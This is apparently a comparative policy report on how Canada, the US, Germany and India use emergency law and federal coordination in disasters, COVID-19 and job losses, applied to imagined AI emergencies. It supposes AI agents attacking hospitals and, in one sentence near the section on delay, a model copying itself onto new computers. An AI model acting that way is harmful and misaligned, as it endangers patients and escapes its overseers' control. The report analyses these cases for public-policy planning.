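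The National Emergencies Act (1976) does not define an emergency. The President declares one and names the other statutes whose special powers he wants to use, choosing from more than a hundred. The most often used is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977), which lets him freeze assets and block transactions in response to foreign threats. Congress can end an emergency, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers if the President vetoes the attempt.

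Under the Defense Production Act (1950), the President can require companies to put government orders ahead of others and can pay them to expand production. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Expiry is a real risk because the act also lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that agencies were still announcing energy projects under the act three weeks after the September deadline. Congress had made the money for these projects available until September 2027, so they don't show whether the power to give priority orders survived.

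### Germany and India

Germany's Länder (states) are responsible for disaster protection in peacetime. Article 35 of the Basic Law requires all national and Land authorities to help each other, and after a natural disaster or "especially serious accident" a Land may call for police from other Länder and for the armed forces. If the danger spans more than one Land, the national government may send soldiers to support the police and may tell Land governments to lend officers to each other, but it does not take over the Länder's disaster agencies. The Constitutional Court held in 2006 that an accident in this sense can be something a person caused on purpose. In 2012 it limited the use of military weapons to exceptional catastrophes.

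India's constitution gives the national government much broader emergency powers. Under Article 352, only if war, external aggression or armed rebellion threatens the country's security can the national government direct the states on any subject and Parliament legislate on the State List, which covers subjects normally left to the states. Parliament narrowed the grounds in 1978, after Indira Gandhi had used "internal disturbance" to declare the emergency of 1975. Article 356 lets the national government take over a state whose government can no longer function constitutionally. The Supreme Court held in *S.R. Bommai v. Union of India* (1994) that courts can review such takeovers. Article 360 applies when India's financial stability or credit is in danger, and no government has ever used it.

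The national government usually uses the Disaster Management Act. Disasters don't appear in any of the constitution's lists, so Parliament passed the act under the Concurrent List entry for social security and unemployment. The act defines a disaster as an event, whether from natural or man-made causes, accident or negligence, that causes substantial loss of life, human suffering, or damage to property or the environment, beyond what the affected community can cope with. The national government can issue directions that bind the states without first making a declaration, and it used them in 2020 to lock down the whole country against COVID-19.

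### Three imagined AI emergencies

Suppose AI agents attack dozens of hospitals in several states or provinces within two weeks, locking patient records and shutting down scanners, and some patients die. In a second case, criminals use cloned voices and fake bank staff to empty thousands of accounts a day across the country. In a third, companies lawfully dismiss 5% of the country's workers within six months because AI systems can do their jobs.

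| Law | Attacks on hospitals | Flood of fraud | Mass layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Emergencies Act | Might | No, with a narrow exception | No |
| US, Stafford Act | Plainly, as an "emergency" | Might | No |
| US, National Emergencies Act | Plainly, against foreign attackers | Plainly, against foreign criminals | Might, with little effect |
| US, Defense Production Act | Might, to replace equipment | No | No |
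| Germany, Art. 35, use of soldiers | Might | No | No |
| India, Art. 352 | Only if a foreign state or armed rebels were behind it | No | No |
| India, Art. 360 | No | Only if it endangered India's finances | Only if it endangered India's finances |
| India, Disaster Management Act | Might | Might | Might |

Even the hospital attacks, the easiest case for emergency law, fit awkwardly under Canada's. A public welfare emergency is doubtful because a deliberate attack is not an accident in the ordinary sense, so sabotage is a better fit. Serious violence is harder to argue if the attackers only want a ransom, because the violence must have a political, religious or ideological purpose. The Federal Court of Appeal also refused to treat making infrastructure unusable as damaging it, and locked files are unusable rather than destroyed. However, the judges found no evidence that anyone's health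 or safety was seriously at stake in 2022, and deaths in hospitals would change that part of the case.

If a foreign government were behind the attacks, cabinet could declare an international emergency instead. The Government of Canada could then control "any specified industry or service", including its equipment and facilities, and this power might extend to a cloud provider or an AI company. The government could not use it to suppress or control the communication of information. It could probably still order the shutdown of an AI agent that breaks into computers, but it might not be able to shut down a chatbot because of what it tells people.

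In the United States, a governor could ask for an emergency declaration on the first day. The attacks would not count as a major disaster unless they caused a fire, flood or explosion, so the larger programme of aid to households would not be available. Barack Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, and it is still in force. The President could use it at once to freeze the attackers' assets, but this would not get the scanners working.

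Germany has already had a smaller case of this kind. On 6 July 2021, ransomware paralysed the offices of Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a rural district in Saxony-Anhalt. Three days later the district declared a disaster, the first in Germany over a cyberattack, which lasted almost seven months. Army specialists helped with the computers. Germany could therefore send experts to hospitals under the general duty of assistance without first deciding whether an attack counts as an accident. In India, the act's definition of a disaster fits a wave of deaths, but states could reply that crime is a matter for their police.

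Emergency powers mostly don't cover fraud. In Canada, fraud is already a crime, so cabinet would struggle to show that no other law could deal with it, and the appeal court has ruled that purely economic harm is not serious violence. The narrow exception is fraud run from abroad, because the definition of threats to security includes deceptive foreign-influenced activity that harms Canada's interests, though cabinet would still have to prove a national emergency. American sanctions fit fraud most clearly because the 2015 emergency covers theft for private gain, but they are little use against fraudsters inside the United States.

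No emergency law plainly covers the layoffs. Canada's act requires a "temporary" situation, and these jobs may never come back. The Stafford Act offers unemployment benefits only to people who lose work because of a major disaster. The Defense Production Act once let American presidents fix wages, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. India's definition of a disaster could be stretched to cover the layoffs because it includes "human suffering", though Parliament had a different kind of harm in mind after the 2004 tsunami. In practice, a national government that wanted to help these workers would use its ordinary powers over benefits and spending.

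### What happened in four disasters

A lack of legal power caused little of the damage in the four disasters below. When a state or province had to ask for national help, it got an answer within a day. The long delays happened because officials did not use the powers they had and because information did not reach them.

**Hurricane Katrina, 2005.** Forecasters placed New Orleans in the storm's path about 56 hours before it came ashore on the morning of Monday 29 August. A House of Representatives inquiry found that Governor Kathleen Blanco and the city's mayor nevertheless delayed a mandatory evacuation until 19 hours before landfall. Blanco asked for a national emergency declaration on Saturday 27 August, and President George W. Bush signed it the same day, so the Stafford Act paperwork was complete before the storm arrived.

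Help was still slow after Hurricane Katrina. A federal disaster official saw a broken levee from a helicopter on Monday evening, yet the Secretary of Homeland Security said he learned of the breaches on Tuesday. Large-scale bus evacuation of the thousands sheltering in the Superdome began only on Thursday. The House inquiry partly blamed a system in which national agencies waited for the state to request each kind of help, while the state could barely find out what it needed. The National Hurricane Center's revised death toll is about 1,400.

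The state and federal governments also disagreed over who should command the troops. The National Guard consists of part-time troops who normally answer to their governor, but the President can call them into national service. Late on Friday 2 September, the White House proposed putting the Guard in Louisiana and the regular army under a single general. Blanco refused the next morning, and Bush sent about 7,200 regular troops under a separate command. He could have overridden her by invoking the Insurrection Act, but his advisers were divided. The dispute probably delayed the regular troops, but it is hard to measure how much harm this did because thousands of Guard members from other states were already arriving.

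In 2006, Congress let presidents use troops in natural disasters without a governor's consent. Governors of both parties objected, and Congress repealed the change in early 2008. It later endorsed a compromise called a dual-status commander, an officer appointed by both the President and the governor who leads federal troops and the state's National Guard through separate chains of command. New York used one after Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

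On 14 July 2021, during the Ahr valley flood, the environment agency of Rhineland-Palatinate issued its highest flood warning for the river Ahr at 17:17. The power to order an evacuation lay with the district of Ahrweiler. Almost six hours later, at 23:09, the district declared a disaster and told people living within 50 metres of the river to leave. The gauge at Altenahr had stopped transmitting more than two hours before that, when the water was already far above the previous record. Twelve residents of a home for disabled people in Sinzig, near the mouth of the river but well outside the 50-metre zone, drowned in the early hours of the next morning.

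The flood killed 135 people in the valley. A committee of the Land parliament investigated for nearly three years, and its members disagreed over how to divide the blame between the district and the Land government. Prosecutors dropped their case against the head of the district in April 2024 because they could not prove that an earlier warning would have saved particular people. Both levels of government had forecasts and the authority to act. Soldiers arrived during the first night and the defence ministry raised a military disaster alert on 16 July, but by then most of the victims were dead. Germany has since added a national system that sends warnings to every mobile phone in an area, and the Länder and districts can use it directly.

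Canada's 2025 wildfires burned more than 8 million hectares, the second-largest area on record. Manitoba declared a province-wide emergency on 28 May, when about 17,000 people had to leave their homes, and asked for military help. The national government agreed the same day, and air force planes soon flew people out of First Nations communities with no usable road. Manitoba asked again in July. For this kind of help, a province sends a request to the national public safety department, ministers decide, and the province stays in charge. The national government did not use the Emergencies Act in either case.

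The system works less smoothly where it is unclear who is in charge. In July 2024, a fire in Jasper National Park, which is national land inside Alberta, destroyed about a third of the buildings in the town of Jasper. The park and the town ran the response together. A review that the town commissioned found that Alberta's government distracted the commanders by repeatedly asking for information and trying to make decisions, though it was not responsible for fighting the fire. Alberta's premier rejected that account.

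A cyclone in 1999 killed almost 10,000 people in Odisha, on India's east coast, and the state set up its own disaster agency within weeks, six years before Parliament passed the national disaster act. National forecasters began tracking Cyclone Fani on 26 April 2019, and the national government released relief money to Odisha and three other states on 30 April. By the time Fani struck near Puri on the morning of 3 May, Odisha had moved at least 1.2 million people, most of them in about a day. The state counted 64 deaths. Restoring electricity took more than a month in parts of Puri district. Odisha had the shelters, the lists of villages and years of drills, and the national government supplied the forecasts, money and rescue teams the state lacked.

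### How American states lend each other staff

Many of the troops who reached Louisiana came through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, an agreement between states that Congress approved in 1996. All fifty states belong to it. Once a governor has declared an emergency, the state posts a request for what it needs, such as nurses or helicopters. Other states reply with offers and prices, and the two sides sign an agreement. The requesting state directs the borrowed staff and later pays the bill.

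The compact settles in advance legal questions that would otherwise take lawyers days. A nurse licensed in Ohio, for example, counts as licensed in Louisiana during the emergency. The state receiving help bears the liability for mistakes made in good faith, while the state sending help covers its own workers' injuries. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, states sent about 66,000 people through the compact, most of them National Guard members. The compact could also work for the hospital attacks, because its definition of an emergency includes technological hazards and man-made disasters, and it requires no decision by the President.

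Canada's provinces share fire crews and aircraft through a centre in Winnipeg that they own jointly with the national government. The centre can move people quickly because the provinces agreed on terms and costs before the fire season began.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A flood happens in a particular place, so forecasters can name the valley at risk, the local fire brigade knows which streets flood first, and a governor can send boats. Odisha's officials could evacuate the coast without permission from anyone outside the state, but they could not withdraw a faulty AI model. An AI product may run on servers in another country, and the people who understand it work for the company that built it.

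Emergency laws are also designed for disasters that spare some places. Canada's act treats an emergency in one province differently from one in several, and the rules in Germany's Article 35 depend on whether the danger crosses a Land border. A faulty update or a fraud technique could hit every state or province on the same day. Mutual aid would then be much less useful. Louisiana could borrow from nearly every other state in 2005 because most of them weren't flooded, but Ohio can't lend investigators whom its own residents need.

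Warnings also work differently for AI. A weather service publishes its forecasts to every level of government at once, whereas an AI company may be the only one to know that its system has failed. Laws that expire after 30 or 90 days are better suited to floods, which recede, than to a model that stays on the market or to permanent job losses.

The evidence from these four disasters is more useful for dealing with the damage an AI system causes than for stopping the system. A hospital that has lost its computers resembles one that has lost its power. Staff go back to paper, ambulances go elsewhere, and the hospital needs outsiders who have practised the job. Borrowed technicians and agreed command arrangements would help there as they do after a storm. Stopping the AI system is a separate task with no equivalent in these disasters, where governments could not stop the rain. Someone can usually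 order an AI system to be stopped, and the quickest route may be an ordinary law aimed at the company, such as the export controls that the United States has used against AI models.

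## What did COVID-19 show about how federations act under pressure?

Unlike a flood or a wildfire, COVID-19 reached almost every state, province and Land within a few weeks in early 2020, so their governments all faced the same problem at once.

### Thirteen countries in 2020

The best comparison is *What Determines the Responses of Multi-Level States to Crises?* (Kleider and Toubeau, 2026), which covers 13 OECD countries with elected regional governments, including Canada, the United States and Germany. It divides 2020 into four periods (January and February, the first wave to May, the summer, and the second wave from October), for a total of 52 observations. Some of the countries, such as France and Japan, are not federations, and the sample excludes India, which is not an OECD member.

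The researchers scored each observation on how much power the regions held over measures such as lockdowns, and on how far the regions and the national government decided together. These scores produced three outcomes. Under coordination, regions keep their powers and help shape a national response. Under centralization, the national government takes control. Under non-coordination, regions set policy without national direction. Germany coordinated throughout 2020, while the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom never did. Belgium and Spain centralized when infections were rising fast and had returned to coordination by the last months of the year.

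To explain the differences, Kleider and Toubeau used fuzzy-set comparison, a method for finding patterns in a few dozen cases. Each case gets a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it fits a description, so a country can be 0.7 coordinated. The method then tests whether a condition is necessary for an outcome. If it were strictly necessary, no case would score higher on the outcome (*y*) than on the condition (*x*). Consistency measures how close the cases come to that:

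consistency = sum of the smaller of *x* and *y* in each case ÷ sum of *y*

Suppose one country scores 0.8 on the condition and 0.7 on the outcome, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. The smaller of each country's two scores add up to 1.3 and the outcome scores to 1.6, so consistency is 1.3 divided by 1.6, or 0.81. Researchers usually require at least 0.9 before they call a condition necessary. Coverage divides the same 1.3 by the sum of the condition scores, 1.4, which gives 0.93. Low coverage suggests that the condition may be so common that it explains little.

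Two conditions passed the test. One is shared institutions, bodies such as Germany's Bundesrat through which regions influence national decisions. The other is disagreement between governing parties, measured by expert ratings of whether each party prioritized containing the virus or keeping the economy open.

| Condition and outcome | Period | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared institutions, for coordination instead of centralization | March–December 2020 | 0.904 | 0.683 |
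| Shared institutions, for coordination instead of centralization | All of 2020 | 0.873 | 0.747 |
| Shared institutions, for coordination instead of non-coordination | March–December 2020 | 0.842 | 0.612 |
| Party disagreement, for non-coordination | All of 2020 | 0.940 | 0.613 |

The result for shared institutions is fragile. It clears the threshold by only 0.004, and only when the researchers exclude January and February and compare coordination with centralization. Kleider and Toubeau conclude that coordination in a crisis cannot happen without shared institutions, but these figures don't support a claim that strong. Switzerland centralized despite having well-developed shared institutions.

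The result for party disagreement is firmer, but disagreement did not always prevent coordination. Australia's governing parties also disagreed, yet its governments coordinated throughout 2020. Kleider and Toubeau attribute this to Australia's shared institutions, its lack of a strong divide between a dominant community and regional nations, and its small number of states. The number of governments matters because *n* governments form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten provinces form 45 pairs, sixteen Länder form 120 and fifty states form 1,225.

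The measure of party disagreement is weak because it gives Canada the same score in all four periods, while the Hamburg research institute GIGA (2023) describes a change during the year. GIGA reports that Canadian governments kept party politics out of the first wave, but that more than half of the provinces gave in to political pressure after October. Kleider and Toubeau's study also cannot show how quickly anyone acted or how many people died, because it measured who made the decisions.

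### Germany: agreements, then a law

The premiers of Germany's sixteen states (Länder) have met regularly since the 1950s, and the chancellor joins them on national questions. Their conference has no power to make law, so each state must put the conference's agreements into its own regulations. On 16 March 2020 the national government and the states agreed to close bars, clubs and most shops. On 22 March they agreed to limit most meetings in public to two people.

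The conference worked less well in the second wave. On 3 March 2021 it agreed on an "emergency brake", under which the Länder would bring back restrictions wherever weekly infections passed 100 per 100,000 residents, but several Länder applied it late or made exceptions. Later that month the conference agreed overnight to shut the country down over Easter. A day later Chancellor Angela Merkel withdrew the plan because there was too little time to carry it out, and apologised. GIGA blames the poor handling of the second wave mainly on party politics before the 2021 elections.

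The national parliament had the power all along to write the brake into law, because infectious disease is a concurrent subject in Germany. The cabinet then approved a bill on 13 April, and it took effect on 23 April. After three days above the threshold, a district automatically got a night curfew and limits on private meetings, without any decision by its Land. The Constitutional Court upheld these rules that November.

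The law took effect ten days after the cabinet approved it, but 51 days after the premiers had agreed on much the same measure. Infections peaked within days of its start, so it is hard to tell how much of the later fall the law caused.

### The United States: fifty buyers

On 16 March 2020 President Donald Trump told governors to try to get respirators and ventilators themselves. Two weeks later Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York compared the market to eBay, with fifty states bidding for the same ventilators and the national disaster agency bidding against them. Massachusetts flew masks from China on the New England Patriots football team's plane. Trump did use the Defense Production Act on 27 March to make General Motors build ventilators. On 3 May seven north-eastern states announced that they would buy equipment together.

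States could still lend each other some equipment because the virus peaked at different times in different places. Oregon, where the outbreak was milder, sent New York 140 ventilators in early April.

Stay-at-home orders show the gap between the first state acting and all states acting. California issued the first statewide order on 19 March. South Carolina's took effect on 7 April, and a few states, including Iowa and South Dakota, never issued one.

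The United States coordinated badly even though it had the most powerful national government of the four. *The strength of a weak centre* (Alexander-Shaw, Ganderson and Schelkle, 2023) argues that this power was part of the problem. Parties fight to control a rich national government that can overrule the states, and governors from the other party have reasons to oppose it. The European Union has little money of its own and its members can leave, so its governments had to cooperate to keep it going.

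The argument fits the politics of 2020 and 2021 better than the first weeks of the pandemic. When Italy asked for help through the EU's disaster scheme on 28 February 2020, no member state responded. France, Germany and the Czech Republic restricted exports of protective equipment, so a weak centre did not prevent hoarding at the start.

### Canada: ten emergencies and no national one

Every Canadian province declared its own emergency between 13 and 22 March 2020, without any national order. In April, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau consulted the premiers about using the Emergencies Act. They opposed it, and the federal cabinet did not declare a national emergency until the 2022 protests.

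Canada's provinces closed businesses and schools, ran the hospitals and organised testing. The national government controlled the borders, bought supplies and paid for most of the income support. When staff in care homes for the elderly could not cope, Ontario and Québec asked for soldiers, and the national government sent them. The four Atlantic provinces restricted entry from the rest of the country, and on 3 July they opened their borders to one another.

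### India: four hours' notice

At 8 p.m. on 24 March 2020, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that all of India would lock down at midnight under the Disaster Management Act. According to GIGA, the national government consulted nobody beforehand and did not convene the Inter-State Council, the body the constitution provides for such discussions. Millions of migrant workers suddenly had no wages and no trains home, and the states had to feed, house and quarantine them.

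Most Indian states had announced lockdowns before the national order, and Kerala had closed schools, banned mass gatherings and begun tracing contacts. According to GIGA, the national government later based its approach on Kerala's.

India's national government extended the lockdown until 31 May 2020 and returned decisions to the states in stages, first by letting them draw their own red, orange and green zones. In the second wave, in April 2021, Modi asked the states to treat lockdowns as a last resort, and each state decided for itself. Governments quarrelled over medical oxygen until the Supreme Court intervened.

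GIGA compared how four states handled the pandemic:

| State | Health infrastructure | GIGA's rating of the response | Estimated deaths per 100,000, January–August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | High | 10 | 49 |
| Odisha | Low | 7.5 | 126 |
| Karnataka | Medium | 3 | 407 |
| Uttar Pradesh | Low | 2 | 20 (to 30 April only) |

The figure for Uttar Pradesh can't be used for comparison because it covers only half the period, and GIGA reports that the state told private laboratories not to test people and undercounted its deaths. Odisha did much better than Karnataka despite having weaker hospitals. GIGA attributes this to committed leadership and to local councils, whose heads received magistrates' powers to quarantine returning migrants. Karnataka's chief minister kept reshuffling the officials and ministers in charge.

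These ratings are partly judgements about leadership, so they cannot prove that leadership caused the results. Kerala also entered the pandemic with better schools and health services than most of India. It had prepared for an oxygen shortage, and in 2021 it supplied oxygen to Karnataka and other neighbours.

### Did division slow governments down or speed them up?

The strongest case that federalism slowed the response comes from Canada. *The Failing Federation* (Attaran, 2020) lists the failures up to June 2020. In early April, no two provinces gave people with symptoms the same advice. More than 50,000 people volunteered to trace contacts at the national health agency's request. By June it appeared that nobody had called on any of them, because the provinces did the tracing and had not asked for volunteers. Provinces competed with each other for masks and chartered planes to China, some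 of which came back empty. The national agency had detailed data on only about 40% of cases.

Attaran, who teaches law and epidemiology in Ottawa, argues that the constitution already gave the national government the powers it needed over quarantine, statistics and emergencies, but that the government was afraid of provoking the provinces. Parliament had limited its own Quarantine Act to international travel in 2005, so the national government could isolate a traveller arriving in Montréal from Miami but could not stop one going from Montréal to Moncton.

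Some of his examples have nothing to do with federalism. Canada began requiring returning travellers to isolate about ten days after Australia did, even though quarantine at the border is an exclusive national power. Ontario and the national government had each let millions of stockpiled masks expire without replacing them, but a country with a single government could have made the same mistake. The unused volunteers do show a jurisdictional gap, because one government had the volunteers while others were responsible for the work they could have done.

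*Federalism in a Time of Plague* covers roughly the same months and counts Canada among the successes, with Australia and Germany, for acting quickly and fairly uniformly. Much of its disagreement with Attaran comes from the choice of comparison. It compares Canada with the United States, where testing was scarce and policy varied widely. Attaran compares Canada with Australia, which had about 100 deaths by June 2020 to Canada's 8,000. Canada had more than fifty times as many deaths per person, though the two countries had been level on cases in mid-March.

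Divided authority may have sped up the first response to COVID-19, because some regions acted early and others copied them. In *Multilevel Crisis Management*, Guderjan, Kölling and Schnabel report that other German Länder adopted Bavaria's early restrictions and Berlin's system of infection indicators. They report similar copying in Canada, India, Argentina and Kenya. In Australia, Victoria learned from other states' mistakes when it designed its quarantine rules. If an early measure fails, the damage also stays in one region. Guderjan and colleagues also present the counterargument that a national government can decide faster and more consistently, especially at the start of a crisis.

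Bavaria told people to stay at home from 21 March 2020, only one day before the national agreement on contact limits. But even short delays matter when infections are growing exponentially. If infections double every three days, a delay of *d* days multiplies them by 2^(*d*/3). A one-day delay increases them by about a quarter, and a ten-day delay, the length of Canada's delay on returning travellers, multiplies them by about ten.

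A national rule can also hold back a region that wants to move faster. The Swiss canton of Ticino, next to the Italian outbreak, ordered non-essential industry to stop on 22 March 2020. National rules did not allow a canton to go that far, but five days later the national government created an exception for cantons in Ticino's position.

Split authority helped most where a region could act with its own staff and legal powers, as Kerala did when it closed schools. It did the most harm where governments had to buy the same scarce goods or where one government's plan needed another's workers. Early action by one region did little for other regions until a conference, a national law or imitation spread it.

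### Deaths in federal and unitary countries

Shafi and Mallinson (2025), in *Policy performance in crisis*, compared 80 countries in 2020. Countries whose regions had more authority tended to have more cases and deaths. Shafi and Mallinson argue that federations have more points at which somebody can block or delay a decision.

Other work finds no such pattern. González (2025), in *Federalism, intergovernmental conflict, and the COVID-19 crises in Latin America*, begins by noting that earlier studies found no clear relationship between deaths and whether a government was federal or unitary. Despite its title, Governing's *How American Style Federalism Is Dangerous to Our Health* also concludes that federal and unitary countries did not differ significantly in performance, and blames the way the American system worked in practice.

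The spread within each type is very wide. Baum, Musolino and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking politically about intersectoral action*, list estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. This selection from their 16 countries gives the running total per 100,000 people:

| Country | Type | By 1 December 2020 | By 1 December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Federal | 4 | 66 |
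| India | Federal | 77 | 266 |
| Belgium | Federal | 158 | 309 |
| United States | Federal | 107 | 418 |
| New Zealand | Unitary | 1 | 50 |
| South Korea | Unitary | 1 | 59 |
| United Kingdom | Unitary, with devolved governments | 112 | 314 |
| Peru | Unitary | 398 | 947 |

*Lessons learned and lessons missed* compares excess deaths in 40 industrialised countries before mass vaccination, and federations were again among both the best and worst performers. Deaths from all causes were 3–6% below the expected level in Australia, New Zealand and Iceland. They were at least 20% above it in the United States and in three unitary countries, Czechia, Slovakia and Poland.

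Several things besides federalism could explain these differences. Australia and New Zealand are islands that could close their borders, although the United Kingdom is also an island country and fared badly. Italy was hit before other European countries knew what to expect. Older populations were more vulnerable. Shafi and Mallinson accounted for age and population density, which are only two of the possible causes.

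Countries also counted COVID-19 deaths differently. Belgium had the highest reported COVID-19 death rate of the eleven Western countries in *Lessons from COVID-19 mortality data across countries* (Corrao, Rea and Blangiardo, 2021), possibly because it used the broadest definition of a COVID-19 death, but it did not have the highest excess mortality. Shafi and Mallinson used reported cases and deaths, so some of the gap they found may reflect which countries counted more fully.

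Differences within countries may be more useful. ContagionLive (2024) reported a JAMA Health Forum analysis estimating that stricter rules in every American state could have reduced excess deaths. Across 445 regions in 26 OECD countries, excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 was higher where regional governments had large responsibilities and too little money to meet them. Once researchers accounted for that mismatch, the degree of decentralisation made no significant difference. This fits a jurisdictional gap in which one government has the duty and another has the money.

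### What carries over to AI

Kleider and Toubeau suggest applying their approach to mass migration and extreme weather, but do not mention AI. Their finding on party disagreement probably applies to AI too, because it concerns how governments behave when they share a problem and want different things. But their ratings cover only the trade-off between the economy and the virus. Governments that agreed about lockdowns could still disagree about restricting an AI product, or the other way round.

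Germany's experience with agreements during COVID-19 applies well to AI harms. If the sixteen premiers agreed to take a faulty grading tool out of schools, each Land would still have to carry out the decision, and some would be late. The national parliament passed its own law in 2021, but it could not do so in this case because the Länder are responsible for schools.

India's lockdown, imposed with four hours' notice, shows a risk of shutting down an AI system quickly. A national government might be right to order a company to switch off a dangerous model overnight. But if hospitals and benefit offices had come to depend on it, constituent units would have to cope with the disruption the next morning, as Indian states had to cope with the migrant workers. Even an hour's warning would help them, provided it did not tip off an attacker.

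The competition among states for supplies during COVID-19 carries over only partly to AI harms. States could easily bid against each other for the few specialists who can investigate a failed AI system. They would have less reason to compete for a software fix, because once the company has written it, giving it to fifty states costs little more than giving it to one.

Much of what worked in 2020 depended on the virus moving from place to place. Oregon could spare ventilators because New York's peak came first, and the Atlantic provinces could keep infected travellers out. Bavaria's restrictions also protected its neighbours, because the infections it prevented could not cross the border. A province that blocks an image generator, by contrast, protects its own residents from some of the harm but does not reduce the number of images people make elsewhere.

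The harm from delay also grows differently. Each infection can cause more infections, so a ten-day delay could mean ten times as many. On the higher estimate, Grok's users made about 270,000 sexualised images a day, and at a steady rate each day of delay would add another 270,000. Some AI harms could grow more like an epidemic, such as a fraud technique that criminals copy from each other or a model that copies itself onto new computers. For those, losing a few days to consultation between governments would be as damaging as it was in March 2020.

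## Who would help workers if AI cost many jobs quickly?

The pandemic put millions of people out of work within weeks, and the income support that followed is the best available test of how quickly a federation can help workers who suddenly lose their jobs. AI has not caused job losses on that scale so far, and economists disagree about how many jobs it has eliminated.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

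Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide loss of jobs in American payroll records up to June 2026. However, workers aged 22 to 25 were falling behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. Since November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

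The researchers do not attribute the whole gap to AI. It shrinks when they account for education, part of it opened before generative AI spread, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But it kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms.

CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Canada's national statistics agency found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially cut hiring or pushed more people out of their jobs. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. The age range is wide, though, and could hide a problem among recent graduates. The Bank of Canada has found that the risk of unemployment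 rose after 2019 in highly exposed occupations, because people who were already out of work had more trouble finding jobs there.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies never refill, and it depends on the reasons companies choose to give. Another firm's tally of announced cuts blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October.

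All of this fits a labour market in which AI mostly reduces hiring, but a downturn could bring layoffs. Goldman estimates that AI could displace one worker in 11 and finds that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until recessions, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026).

### From layoff notice to retraining

Suppose a customer-service contractor dismisses 300 of the 800 people at one site because an AI system can take the calls. Which governments would be involved depends on the country.

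| | Who hears of the layoff in advance | Who pays benefits | Who retrains the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Workers, the state and the local government | The state, under national rules | States and local boards, mostly with national money |
| Canada | Workers and the province | The national government | The province, largely with national money |
| Germany | The works council and the national employment agency | The national employment agency | The national employment agency |
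| India | Workers and, usually, the state government | A national insurance fund, for some formal workers | State or national funds, partly financed by employers |

In the United States, the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A layoff counts if it affects at least 500 people at a single site, or at least 50 people who make up a third or more of the staff there. A call centre that dismisses 300 people must therefore give notice if they are at least a third of its staff, but not if it employs 1,000. A company that replaces people a few at a time may never reach the threshold.

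Under the federal WARN Act, employers must send notice of large layoffs to the state and local government as well as to workers. The U.S. Labor Department can't enforce the act, so workers who get no warning must sue. Some states have stricter rules. New York requires 90 days' notice, and since March 2025 it has asked employers on its notice form whether automation contributed to the layoffs.

The dismissed worker then claims unemployment insurance from the state. National law sets broad conditions, and states decide who qualifies, how much they get and for how long. Florida pays at most $275 a week, normally for 12 weeks, while Massachusetts pays some claimants more than $1,000 a week for about half a year. State taxes on employers fund the benefits, and the national government pays most of the administrative costs. The national government funds retraining through a separate programme, sending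 money to the states and then to local boards that pay for courses.

In Canada, an Ontario call centre dismissing 300 people would have to give the workers and the province 12 weeks' notice. If a bank ran the call centre itself, it would have to notify the federal labour minister 16 weeks ahead. Both groups would then apply to the same federal programme, Employment Insurance, which replaces 55% of earnings up to a limit. For training they would go to the province, which runs most courses with Employment Insurance money under an agreement with the federal government.

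In Germany, the Federal Employment Agency handles most of the response to layoffs. An employer planning mass layoffs must consult its works council, the elected staff body, and notify the agency, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until a month after the notice. The agency also finances retraining and pays unemployment benefit, which is 60% of previous net pay, or 67% for parents, usually for up to a year. The sixteen Länder have little part in these steps. The agency has local offices across the country, so this is one of the few fields in which the national government has its own staff near the people affected.

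India's new labour codes require factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers to get the government's permission before dismissing workers. The call centre would not need permission, but it would have to give a month's notice or pay, inform the state government, and pay dismissed workers 15 days' wages for each year of service. It would also owe a reskilling fund 15 days' wages for each dismissed worker. A national insurance scheme has offered half pay for up to 90 days, but only to people whose wages were below a ceiling that long stood at 21,000 rupees a month. Many software engineers earn too much to qualify.

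Roughly nine in ten Indian workers are outside this system because they work informally, without a contract or an employer who would report a layoff. If AI eliminated many office jobs in an Indian city, the cooks and drivers who served those offices would lose income too, and no layoff notice would record it.

### The American test in 2020

On 27 March 2020, Congress created three unemployment programmes in the CARES Act, its main pandemic relief law. One added $600 a week to every benefit, and another paid up to 13 extra weeks to people whose benefits had run out. The third, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), covered people who don't qualify for ordinary unemployment insurance, such as the self-employed and people with little work history. The national government supplied the money, and the states had to pay it out.

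According to *COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General, states took an average of 38 days after the CARES Act passed to make their first Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) payment, 25 days for the $600 supplement and 50 days for the extra weeks of benefits. Across all the programmes, the fastest start took 3 days and the slowest 111. CBS News reported that PUA payments began after 3 days in New Hampshire and 10 in New York. These figures measure when a state first paid anybody, not how long a typical claimant waited.

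Payments on claims were also late. The Labor Department expects states to make 87% of first payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on state rules, and the national rate was close to that before the pandemic.

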